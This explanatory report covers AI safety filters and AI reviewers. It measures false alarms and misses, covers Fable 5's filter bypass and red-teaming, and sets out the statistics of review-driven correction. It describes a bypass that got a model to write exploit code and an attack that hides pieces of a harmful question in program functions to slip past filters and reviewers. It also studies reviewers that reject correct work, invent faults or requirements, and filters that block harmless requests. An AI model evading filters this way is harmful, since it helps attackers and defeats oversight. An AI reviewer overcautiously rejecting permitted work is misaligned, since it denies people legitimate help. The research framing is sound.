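On June 12 the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity filters. Their technique got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic suspended access for everyone. When the government lifted the controls on June 30, Anthropic announced a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the new filter also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and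 debugging, but didn't say how much more often.

Anthropic considered the bypass minor. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If Anthropic is right, the new filter burdened ordinary programmers to block something they could get elsewhere.

#### The August update and Fable 5.1

Anthropic designed Fable 5's launch filter to block almost all biology questions. On August 7, it introduced a version with more detailed rules about what to allow, and reported that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its testing. Users could now ask about lab results, symptoms and school biology. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, but by then the fallback model was the newer Opus 5, so a false alarm probably did less harm than in June.

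The 85% refers to biology fallbacks, so total fallbacks must have fallen by less if the other filters stayed the same. If biology had caused 40 of every 100 fallbacks, the update would have removed 34 of the 100. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced the next version of the model, also reports an 85% drop, but in how often the filters fire on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. That figure covers only false alarms on easy questions, whereas the August figure counted every biology-related fallback, including those on research questions that the company still wants to block.

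In the same announcement, Anthropic also describes the cybersecurity improvement in two different ways. The summary lists 60% fewer false positives, but the details tell Claude Code users to expect around 60% fewer interventions per session. An intervention can be a correct block, so the two statements are equivalent only if correct and mistaken blocks fell in the same proportion. Part of the fall also came from a policy change, because Fable 5.1 is allowed to search for software vulnerabilities and Fable 5 was not. Such a change can reduce the number of flags without making the filter any better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

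The table lists what each figure counts and what evidence about misses came with it.

| Date or version | Change or rate | What it counts | Evidence about misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | under 5% | sessions with a fallback | attack tests |
| June 10 | about 0.03% | traffic affected by the hidden filter | none |
| June 30 | more flags, no rate | harmless coding and debugging requests | over 99% of attempts with one technique blocked |
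| August 7 | down about 85% | biology-related fallbacks in testing | a check that the filter "generally" still triggers, no rate |
| Fable 5.1, biology | down 85% | flags on benign elementary biology and medical requests | no rate |
| Fable 5.1, cybersecurity | down about 60% | interventions per Claude Code session | attack tests found no jailbreak of critical severity |

None of these announcements gives a miss rate for live traffic, so we can't tell whether misses rose, fell or stayed the same when false alarms fell.

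### Why misses are harder to see

Misses are harder to count than false alarms. A false alarm leaves a record and often an annoyed user, while a miss looks like any other answered request, and the person who got the answer has no reason to report it. In the example of a million requests, reviewers who read all 5,095 flagged requests would find the 95 catches and know the filter's precision exactly. A random sample of a few hundred flags would be enough to show that most were false alarms. But the five misses are among the 994,905 requests that passed, and reviewers would have to read about 450,000 of those, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of finding even one miss.

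Smaller samples can make a filter look better than it is. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 passed requests and find nothing harmful. By a standard statistical rule, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 passed requests are harmful. But a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean about 300 misses in the full million. With 95 catches and 300 misses, the filter's recall would be 24%. Reviewers couldn't tell from this sample alone whether recall was 24% or 95%.

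Reviewers can search for missed harmful requests more efficiently by reading the allowed requests that the filter came closest to flagging. This method tends to overlook well-disguised requests. Anthropic describes an attack that splits a harmful question into pieces, hides them in the functions of a computer program, and asks the model to reassemble them. A filter fooled by this could give the request a low score, so reviewers who read only borderline requests would miss it.

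In one test, *PGuard* sent only flagged answers to a stronger filter, which cut the share of Alpaca answers blocked from 0.215% to 0.056%. This removes false alarms but can't uncover misses, because the stronger filter never reads answers the first filter passed. Running it on a random sample of those answers would reveal some misses, but not those that both filters miss.

All of these checks require someone to keep the conversations. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic began storing all traffic to the model for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false positives. Business customers objected to the loss of privacy. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced a system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage, where the customer's staff do any human review by default. This protects confidential work, but Anthropic's own reviewers see less of the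 evidence.

### What appeals and silent runs can show

Appeals are an easy way to collect information about false alarms. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for the later models Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, asks users to report mistaken blocks and directs security and life-science professionals to programs that can give them looser filters. The page gives no false-positive rates, but it states that, as of September 2026, they were lowest for the biology, distillation and AI-development filters, which leaves cybersecurity with a higher rate.

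The number of appeals is a poor estimate of the number of false alarms. Many people will rephrase the question or use another chatbot instead of appealing, and some appeals will be against blocks that were correct. Users may also not understand why they were blocked, because the filters on these models check files, web search results and stored memories as well as the user's message. Someone who asks for a summary of a web page can set off a filter with text they have never seen. Appeals could fall because the filter has improved or because the people it used to block have left.

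Silent runs avoid this problem because they record every flag without depending on complaints. A company can also run an old and a new filter on the same traffic and have people review only the requests on which they disagree. If only the new filter flags a request, either the old one missed something or the new one raised a false alarm, and a reviewer can usually tell which. This comparison misses harmful requests that both filters pass, and it can't show how people would react to being blocked. An honest user may rephrase a question several times and cause several flags, and an attacker can learn from each block what to change.

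To find misses, companies rely mainly on red-teaming, in which they invite people to attack the system. Anthropic reports that attackers found one serious weakness in its second-generation constitutional classifiers in about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. Before Fable 5's launch, outside attackers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Three days after the launch, the US government was already acting on Amazon's narrower bypass.

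These results show how much effort an attack takes, but not what share of real harmful requests gets through. Even a high recall in such tests depends on whether they count whole attempts or single turns. According to Anthropic, Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts (99%) on a benchmark that asks a model to exploit flaws in browser software. The flag came after 27 turns on average, so the filters let through much of the work done before the flag.

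## Why do reviewers flag acceptable work?

Experiments suggest four causes of false alarms: prompts to look for faults, missing context or invented requirements, topics that a model associates with harm, and training that rewards finding problems. None of these makes every reviewer too strict, and some reviewers accept almost everything, including work that is plainly wrong.

### Prompts that ask for faults

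Jin and Chen tested how the wording of a review request changes the verdict. They paired a correct program with a buggy one for each of more than 700 short programming tasks from three public benchmarks. Five models read a task description and one of the programs, without running any code, and judged whether the program met the description. The shortest prompt required only a yes or no. Another also required a brief explanation, and the longest required the model to explain any failure and supply a corrected program.

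The table shows the results on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python tasks.

| Model | False alarms: verdict only | False alarms: with explanation | False alarms: with explanation and fix | Misses: verdict only | Misses: with explanation | Misses: with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
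| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 7.3% | 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.7% | 6.1% |

GPT-4o rejected 43 of the correct programs when it had to give only a verdict, and 120 when it also had to give an explanation and a fix, as the longest prompt required. The longest prompt added 77 false alarms and caught the only four buggy programs that GPT-4o had missed. Half of the programs in this test were buggy. Where bugs are rarer, there would be even more false alarms for each extra bug caught. On MBPP, a larger benchmark, GPT-4o and Llama each rejected about 88% of the correct programs under the longest prompt.

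In that prompt, the model gives its verdict first, then writes an explanation and a fix only if the verdict was no. GPT-4o has no hidden reasoning step before it replies, so its written explanation can't have led it to the verdict. The request for extra steps was enough to change the answer, perhaps because asking for a fix implies that something is broken. Jin and Chen found 61 replies in which GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict. In 93% of these, the model rejected the program and then wrote an explanation that supported accepting it.

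The effect is much less certain for some of the other models. Asking Mistral for an explanation lowered its false-alarm rate and doubled its miss rate. Jin and Chen also report a second set of results for the longest prompt, which they used as the baseline for a remedy they tested. In this set, Claude's false-alarm rate on HumanEval is 46% instead of 36%, and Gemini's is 25% instead of 34%. These differences are about as large as the prompt's apparent effect on those two models. GPT-4o's rate is nearly the same in both sets (71% and 73%), so its increase is very unlikely to be due to chance.

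Telling a reviewer which errors to look for can also make it flag acceptable work. According to *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), prompts optimized for finding errors led models to reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs.

But a more detailed prompt can help a reviewer find more errors without causing more false alarms. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how well a judge model found errors in written chains of reasoning, including omitted steps. With a generic prompt, the judge found 31% of the omissions. A prompt based on a list of error types raised this to 79% with no increase in false alarms, apparently because it told the judge what to look for. A third prompt, aimed specifically at omissions, raised it to 90%, but the false-alarm rate on sound reasoning rose from 20% to 50%, apparently because the judge began to see omissions that weren't there. The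 judge also became worse at finding contradictions and invented facts.

### Missing context and invented requirements

A reviewer that rejects correct work has to give some reason for it. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct programs by their main complaint:

| Complaint | Share | What the model claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 48.2% | The algorithm is wrong or lacks a step, often with no example of an input that fails |
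| Added requirement | 14.1% | The program breaks a rule that the task never stated |
| Boundary error | 13.2% | The program goes wrong at the edge of a range, for example by using "less than" where it needs "at most" |
| Misread specification | 11.7% | The program violates the task, which the model has misunderstood |

The models mostly claimed that working programs would fail. They rarely complained about style, speed or numerical precision, so high standards don't explain most of the false alarms. However, the categories record only what a model wrote, and a vague complaint about faulty logic doesn't show what triggered it.

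Even when the models correctly rejected a buggy program, they often misdiagnosed the bug. On HumanEval, GPT-4o's explanations gave the right type of bug in 59% of its correct rejections. It may therefore have rejected some of these programs more because it tends to reject code than because it found the actual bug.

In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight models judge 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions, some written by people and the rest by the same models. They used test suites to determine which functions were correct, then read a random sample of 15 cases per model in which it had rejected a correct function. In 33% of these cases, the model had invented the fault, either by criticizing a statement that wasn't in the function or by wrongly claiming that the function ignored a requirement. In another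 19%, the model misunderstood the code.

Missing context was a less common reason for rejecting correct code. Some models flagged code that wasn't shown to them, even when it was part of Java's standard library. Others applied requirements nobody had set, such as efficiency. In a few cases the model was right to reject the function, but the tests were too weak to reveal the fault.

Missing context accounted for a larger share of misses (32% of the sampled cases). Crupi and colleagues also repeated their analysis on 138 functions that depend only on the standard libraries. The models judged these no better, so lack of context can't be the main reason for their errors on this benchmark.

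Context probably matters more in large software projects, where a change can affect many other files. Trębacz and colleagues compared a GPT-5 reviewer that saw only the changed lines with one that could read the whole project and run code. The reviewer with more access caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Because it had both abilities, the comparison can't separate the value of context from that of running code.

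AI reviewers also invent requirements outside programming. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes using an AI model to check work in economic theory. The model flagged differences in convention and a lack of generality that the result didn't need. The paper reports one researcher's experience and does not count how often this happened.

Reviewers can also reject code because of differences that don't affect what it does. Crupi and colleagues took functions that GPT-4-turbo had correctly accepted and rewrote them without changing their behavior, for example by renaming a variable or swapping one kind of loop for another. GPT-4-turbo then rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python ones, though some of these reversals may be due to chance. By comparison, it rejected at least 88% of the versions in which the researchers had planted a bug.

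### Topics that a model associates with harm

When a reviewer checks for harm instead of correctness, certain words and subjects can make acceptable text look suspicious. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, using online comments that people had labeled harmless. GPT-3.5 flagged one of them, "Yes you are", as toxic.

Offensive words explain many of these false alarms. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a yes-or-no verdict on about 78,000 harmless comments from three datasets. It flagged 50% of those that contained an offensive word and 7% of those that didn't. Comments without offensive words still made up 42% of the false alarms because most of the comments were of this kind.

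Some of the flags were arguably correct, because one dataset labels only hate speech, so other insults count as harmless. The form of the question also affected the number of false alarms, which fell from 10,466 to 5,053 when GPT-4o rated each comment from 1 to 5 and only a 4 or 5 counted as a flag. This part of the study used only comments labeled harmless, so it didn't measure how many toxic ones the stricter threshold would miss.

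Wang and colleagues tested whether the topic itself affects the verdict by adding different introductions to the same 5,000 harmless comments. The neutral one was "In a discussion about something, someone commented:". The others named a topic and a kind of speaker. The table shows the share of comments each model flagged.

| Topic and speaker | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "something", "someone" | 0.98% | 0.60% | 5.56% |
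| workplace, a colleague | 1.34% | 0.74% | 5.02% |
| politics, a Democrat | 1.36% | 0.60% | 5.74% |
| politics, a politician | 1.88% | 0.86% | 6.16% |
| politics, a Republican | 2.14% | 0.76% | 6.62% |

GPT-3.5's false alarms rose from 49 to 107 when an introduction attributed the comments to a Republican, and to 68 when it attributed them to a Democrat. An introduction can legitimately change what a comment means, and the people who labeled the comments never saw these introductions. But this doesn't explain the gap between the parties well, because the two introductions differ only in the party's name.

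The effect is real but small. The largest increase for any model was 1.2 percentage points, and for GPT-4 the "Republican" introduction added only eight flags in 5,000 comments. Llama flagged more than 5% of the comments whatever the introduction, so most of its false alarms must have had other causes.

### Training that rewards finding more

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and then rated several critiques of the altered version. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these ratings, and trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Most of the training examples contained a planted bug, so the critic got little training on code without bugs.

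Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to include nitpicks and bugs that didn't exist. Similarly, models that reported more nonexistent bugs also caught more real ones.

The researchers could adjust this balance without retraining. For each piece of code, a search procedure produced 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of:

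reward model's score + length modifier × number of passages criticized

A larger length modifier favors critiques that raise more points. These critiques are more thorough but contain more false claims. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would be best for improving ChatGPT, because testing each one would have meant collecting ratings and training all over again.

CriticGPT is sometimes a poor example of training that makes a critic too eager. It produced nitpicks and invented bugs much more often than human reviewers did, but less often than ChatGPT prompted to do the same job. Contractors were told to prefer accurate, concise critiques, and CriticGPT seems to have picked up this preference in training. Without the search step, it was even more cautious and could be less thorough than ChatGPT. The pressure to find more problems came largely from the length modifier. OpenAI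 reported that its trainers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring bugs, partly because CriticGPT nitpicked less.

Both of the main test sets contained only code with known bugs, so they don't measure how often CriticGPT would criticize code without bugs. In a closer test, McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, people rechecked the answer with the critique in front of them, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. The rest were false alarms or complaints about something minor. The critic was still useful, because people who rechecked "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly poor ratings to only 6%.

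OpenAI's later code reviewer gives up some recall for higher precision. Trębacz and colleagues accept an over-sensitive checker while a model is being trained to write code, because the aim there is to catch as many mistakes as possible. That checker can also use extra information about what the task requires. A reviewer for working programmers, however, has to guess their intentions, and they will stop using it if it wastes their time. The team warns that using one checker for both jobs could make it fail at both.

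Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of this reviewer's comments. The other 47.3% aren't all false alarms, since a programmer can agree with a comment but decide it isn't worth acting on. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* uses a much more flattering measure, the share of findings that the company's engineers marked as incorrect, which was less than 1%. Its reviewer checks suspected bugs before reporting them. Engineers may ignore a wrong comment without marking it, though, so the true error rate could be higher.

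Newer models still differ in how much they report. CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, divides the models it has tested into those that catch more and those that say less but are right more often. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 69.7% of the known problems in the company's tests, but only 31.6% of its comments were worth keeping. Claude Opus 5, at a high effort setting, made the comments that were most often worth keeping but caught a low share of the problems. CodeRabbit ran these tests itself and cautions that it changed its methods between reports.

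### Reviewers that accept too much

The strongest evidence of the opposite bias, toward accepting flawed work, comes from programming education. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts had labeled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call this "agreeableness bias".

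Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so even a judge that rarely rejects feedback can have more false alarms than catches. Out of 1,000 pieces of feedback, 75 would be invalid. A judge that accepts 96% of the valid pieces and catches 25% of the invalid ones would flag 37 valid pieces and 19 invalid ones, so about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strictest judge in the study, caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. That is about 150 false alarms and 40 catches per 1,000 pieces.

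The two tasks differ, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Jin and Chen's. The students' programs were all wrong, and the feedback pointed out faults in them, so a judge that accepted invalid feedback was usually agreeing with a mistaken criticism. A model that sees faults too readily could therefore look too strict when it reviews code and too lenient when it reviews criticism of code. Neither study tested this explanation, but it fits both sets of results.

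It can't explain every lenient reviewer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews research on verifiers, which are models that mark answers as right or wrong, often to provide a training signal for other models. It concludes that verifiers mostly lean towards accepting answers. On a set of mathematics problems, for example, one verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Another, AceMath-7B-RM, was much stricter, accepting 2.0% of wrong answers and rejecting 39.2% of right ones. The wrong answers it was tested on were artificially corrupted versions of other answers, which may be easier to detect than natural mistakes.

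### What decides which way a reviewer leans

No single factor explains why reviewers flag acceptable work, but the prompt has the clearest experimental support as a cause. Jin and Chen changed the prompt while keeping the models and programs the same, and GPT-4o's false-alarm rate on HumanEval changed by 47 percentage points. Crupi and colleagues found that their results changed little across four prompts, with and without a request for an explanation. But they compared the prompts by Cohen's kappa, which measures how well the verdicts agreed with the tests. Like F1, kappa combines false alarms and missed faults, so it can stay much the same while a reviewer becomes stricter.

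How often a reviewer flags acceptable work also depends on the material under review. With the same prompt, GPT-4-turbo was too strict on Python functions, rejecting 54% of correct ones and accepting 35% of faulty ones. On Java functions it was too lenient, rejecting 28% of correct ones and accepting 50% of faulty ones.

Reviewers may also reject correct code more often when a person wrote it. GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the Java functions written by people, all of which passed their tests, compared with 28% of all correct Java functions. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code looks less natural to a language model. Another possible reason is that people had solved every problem in the set, while the models' correct solutions probably came mostly from the easier problems, where a reviewer is less likely to make mistakes.

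Differences between models are easy to find but hard to explain, because companies rarely publish enough about their training. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (Pusch, Courtiol and Conrad, 2026) gave five models the same prompt and the same 90 database queries about films. The researchers had put errors into 75 of the queries and left 15 correct. The models had to explain each query and point out any errors.

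| Model | Correct queries flagged | Faulty queries caught |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 7 of 15 (47%) | 68% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5 of 15 (33%) | 85% |
| o1-preview | 1 of 15 (7%) | 88% |
| o3-mini | 0 of 15 | 77% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model, through its online service | 0 of 15 | 89% |

The false-alarm figures are weak evidence because each rests on only 15 queries and a single author scored the answers. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1 70B's false-alarm rate runs from about 25% to 70%, and a model with no false alarms in this test could still have a true rate of up to 20%. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Pusch and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in false alarms between any two models.

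The results for faulty queries are firmer, and they don't suggest that a reviewer has to be over-strict to find errors. DeepSeek-R1 70B flagged the most correct queries and caught the fewest faulty ones. DeepSeek's online model caught significantly more faulty queries without flagging any of the 15 correct ones.

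## How do you count corrections that help against corrections that harm?

Recall and the false-alarm rate describe a reviewer's verdicts, but not how the work changes afterward. A model may leave its answer unchanged after a correct criticism, or revise it after a mistaken criticism and still get it right. To find out whether review improves the work, an evaluator has to score the same items with and without review and compare the scores item by item.

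### The paired design

Each item falls into one of four groups, based on whether its answer is right or wrong before and after review: right-right, right-wrong, wrong-right, or wrong-wrong. Only right-wrong and wrong-right items change overall accuracy. Miscorrections, where one wrong answer replaces another, count as wrong-wrong.

In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) had two small language models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, solve the same 500 arithmetic problems. Each model then solved them again after reading the other's worked solutions. The counting works the same way for a critic, though neither model was acting as one.

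| Model | Right-right | Right-wrong | Wrong-right | Wrong-wrong | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, after reading Mistral's solutions | 305 | 114 | 32 | 49 | 83.8% | 67.4% |
| Mistral, after reading Llama 3.2's solutions | 163 | 10 | 263 | 64 | 34.6% | 85.2% |

Mistral's solutions led Llama to correct 32 wrong answers but also to change 114 right answers to wrong ones. Comparing only Llama's accuracy with and without those solutions would show a large loss but hide the corrections.

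Reitich also works out what can be learned from a paper that publishes only accuracies. In a test by Huang and colleagues (2024), GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 grade-school math problems, and the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so the review could have fixed between zero and nine answers and spoiled between eight and 17. The recovery rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. In another version of the test, the model revised only answers known to be wrong, so it couldn't spoil any right ones. The number of right answers rose from 191 to 195, so it fixed exactly four.

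The comparison also needs the same scoring rule before and after review. *The Calibration Floor* (2026), a study of small and medium-sized models that revise their own answers, separates changes in content from changes in format because some apparent corrections only repair the format. If a scoring program can't read a correct answer the first time but can read it the second time, it counts a fix even though the content hasn't changed.

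*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) shows how much the scoring rule can matter. Olmo-3.1-32B answered 47.5% of a set of math problems correctly, then reviewed each answer and decided whether to keep or change it. Accuracy after review was 48.6% when the scorer applied those decisions, but 26.8% when the scorer looked for a final answer in the model's second reply.

An evaluator should also check what would have happened without criticism, because a model that tries again will change some of its answers anyway. With agents, the runs with and without criticism have to start from the same state, since an agent's actions change the files and accounts it works on.

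### From two rates to a net change

Let *a* be the initial accuracy, *r* the recovery rate and *d* the damage rate. A share 1 − *a* of all items starts out wrong, and review fixes a fraction *r* of them, which adds (1 − *a*)*r* to the accuracy. A share *a* starts out right, and review spoils a fraction *d* of them, which subtracts *ad*. Therefore:

net change = (1 − a)r − ad

This formula is exact for the items that the evaluator scored. Llama fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers (39.5%) and spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones (27.2%), so its net change was:

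0.162 × 0.395 − 0.838 × 0.272 ≈ −0.164

That is the fall of 16.4 percentage points in the table. Llama's recovery rate was higher than its damage rate, but it started with about five times as many right answers as wrong ones.

To find the break-even error rate, write *e* for the initial error rate, 1 − *a*, and set the gain equal to the loss:

er = (1 − e)d, which gives e = d / (r + d)

Review raises accuracy only if the initial error rate is above the break-even rate, at which review fixes as many answers as it breaks. Llama's break-even rate was 41%, but only 16% of its initial answers were wrong. Mistral's was 7%, and 65% of its initial answers were wrong.

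Equivalently, review helps on balance if *r*/*d* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). At 50% initial accuracy, the recovery rate only has to exceed the damage rate. At 75% it has to be more than three times as high, and at 95% more than 19 times. If a model starts at 95% and review spoils more than about 5.3% of its right answers, even fixing every wrong answer wouldn't make up for the damage.

The next table applies this to five selected cases in which a model reviewed its own answers. Two come from *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which splits self-correction into the ability to keep right answers and the ability to fix wrong ones. Two more come from Zhang. These four cases use GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

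In the fifth case, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026, *SIRIS*) asked 13 models to choose the best of four designs for a computer system. The models could consult a simulator with a planted flaw, which made it recommend the wrong design in half of the problems. After choosing, each model got a second turn to review its choice.

| Model | Initial accuracy | Recovery rate | Damage rate | Ratio of rates | Ratio needed to break even | Final accuracy |
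|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (Zhang) | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 43.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Hwang and colleagues) | 51.1% | 36.5% | 11.2% | 3.2 | 1.0 | 63.2% |
| Llama3-8B (Yang and colleagues) | 71.0% | 44.9% | 8.3% | 5.4 | 2.4 | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Yang and colleagues) | 93.6% | 23.9% | 3.2% | 7.5 | 14.6 | 92.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (Zhang) | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | 10.7 | 12.3 | 92.2% |

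The two models with the best ratios lost accuracy, while the model with the worst ratio gained the most. Llama-3.1-8B changed nearly a fifth of its correct answers to wrong ones, but it had few correct answers to begin with.

The break-even rate also predicts the error rate a model approaches if it reviews its work repeatedly. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if both rates stay constant, accuracy moves toward *r*/(*r* + *d*) wherever it started, so the error rate moves toward *d*/(*r* + *d*), the break-even rate. With the rates in the table, GPT-4 Turbo would end up at about 88% accuracy and Llama3-8B at about 84%. The theory closely matched measured accuracies over five rounds of review.

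However, rates measured on one set of tasks may not hold on another. Reitich used rates from some arithmetic problems to predict accuracy on others. For one pairing of models, the average error was 0.8 percentage points when both sets had the same mix of simple and complex problems. The error rose to 7.1 points when the new set had only one level of complexity, and using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8. An operator who measures the two rates on easy tasks could therefore badly misjudge the effect of review on hard ones.

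#### The link to false alarms

*The Calibration Floor* splits each rate in a way that connects it to the reviewer's verdicts. If a model revises only the answers that a check flags, then:

recovery rate = recall × share of flagged wrong answers that become right

damage rate = false-alarm rate × share of flagged right answers that become wrong

Suppose a reviewer has 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, and when the model revises flagged answers, it fixes half of the wrong ones and spoils half of the right ones. The recovery rate is 40%, the damage rate is 5% and the break-even error rate is about 11%. If the false-alarm rate doubles to 20%, the break-even rate rises to 20%. If the false-alarm rate stays at 10% and recall rises to 100%, the break-even rate falls only to about 9%.

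According to *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, a low damage rate can also mean that the model mostly ignores the reviewer, so uptake has to be measured separately.

### Could the difference be chance?

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, checks whether a net change could easily be due to chance. It uses only the items that changed. If review made no difference on balance, each changed item would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like the toss of a fair coin. With *f* fixes and *b* breaks, the test calculates:

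z = (f − b) / √(f + b)

A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) compares two methods on 20 items in a small example. Both methods are right on seven items and wrong on four, and these 11 items don't affect the significance test. On the other nine, the new method fixes eight of the old method's errors and breaks one item that the old method got right. With so few changes, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability directly. Nine tosses of a fair coin split 8–1 or more unevenly about 3.9% of the time, so the improvement is significant.

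The test doesn't measure the size of the improvement. Eight fixes and one break among 20 items raise accuracy by 35 percentage points, but among 2,000 items they raise it by 0.35 points. The *p*-value, the probability of a split at least this uneven if review made no difference, is the same in both cases.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that the direct coin-toss version is so cautious that it often misses real differences. They recommend subtracting the probability of the exact split observed from the *p*-value, which lowers it from 3.9% to 2.1% in the example. With this "mid-*p*" version, the chance of a false positive stayed at or below the intended 5% in all 9,595 scenarios they checked. If no items changed, *z* is undefined because its formula divides by zero.

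Phi-4-reasoning-plus fixed 27 answers and broke 31, a small loss that could easily be chance (*z* is about −0.5). GPT-4's fall from 191 to 183 correct answers could be strong or weak evidence of harm, depending on how many answers the review fixed and broke, which is unknown. If it broke eight and fixed none, the direct calculation gives a *p*-value of 0.8%. If it broke 17 and fixed nine, the *p*-value is 17%.

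McNemar's test assumes that the items are independent. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 31 answers and broke 10, which gives a *z* of 3.3, but its 174 answers came from 58 problems attempted three times each. Treating the answers as independent makes the result look more certain than it is.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, shows how large a paired test has to be. For an 80% chance of detecting a net change at the 5% level, the number of items needed is roughly:

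7.85 × (share of items that change − net change²) / net change²

If review changes the correctness of 5% of items, detecting a gain of one percentage point takes about 3,900 items. If it changes 10%, detecting the same gain takes about 7,800, because the extra fixes and breaks add noise. Testing separate sets of items with and without review would usually take even more items. In 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that a standard formula for unpaired tests required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired one.

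### Apple's *Reinforced Agent*

*Reinforced Agent*, by Ta and colleagues at Apple, tested tool-call review with an agent that used GPT-4o. When the reviewer found an error in a proposed call, the system passed the reviewer's criticism to the agent, which proposed a new call. This continued until the reviewer approved the call or the agent reached the review limit.

The main benchmark was the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which consists of single requests. In most tasks the agent has to call the right tool correctly, and in the rest it has to recognize that no available tool fits. Without review, the agent scored 90.9% on the tool tasks and 84.9% on the no-tool tasks.

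Ta and colleagues summarized the effect of review with three measures. "Helpfulness" counts the agent's errors that the reviewer corrects, "harmfulness" counts the correct responses that it makes wrong, and the "benefit-to-risk ratio" is helpfulness divided by harmfulness. They compared three reviewers:

| Reviewer | Prompt | Tool tasks | No-tool tasks | Helpfulness | Harmfulness | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
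| GPT-4o | minimal | 89.5% | 90.0% | 30.2% | 14.2% | 2.1:1 |
| GPT-4o | detailed | 91.0% | 90.4% | 34.9% | 12.9% | 2.7:1 |
| o3-mini | detailed | 91.8% | 91.0% | 36.8% | 11.7% | 3.1:1 |

The detailed prompt told the reviewer to accept sensible defaults and not be pedantic. With GPT-4o, this prompt raised helpfulness and lowered harmfulness. Switching to o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, improved both again. Accuracy differs by less than one percentage point between the last two rows.

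#### Fixing an over-skeptical reviewer

In 23% of cases, the reviewer caused needless extra rounds of review by rejecting valid tool calls as "incomplete". Ta and colleagues added an instruction that a response containing only a tool call is complete, and the share fell to 8%.

They then used an automated procedure in which a model rewrote the reviewer's prompt based on the reviewer's mistakes. The prompt grew from 358 to 1,599 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. With GPT-5 mini as the reviewer, accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.5% on the tool tasks and from 87.6% to 90.4% on the no-tool tasks.

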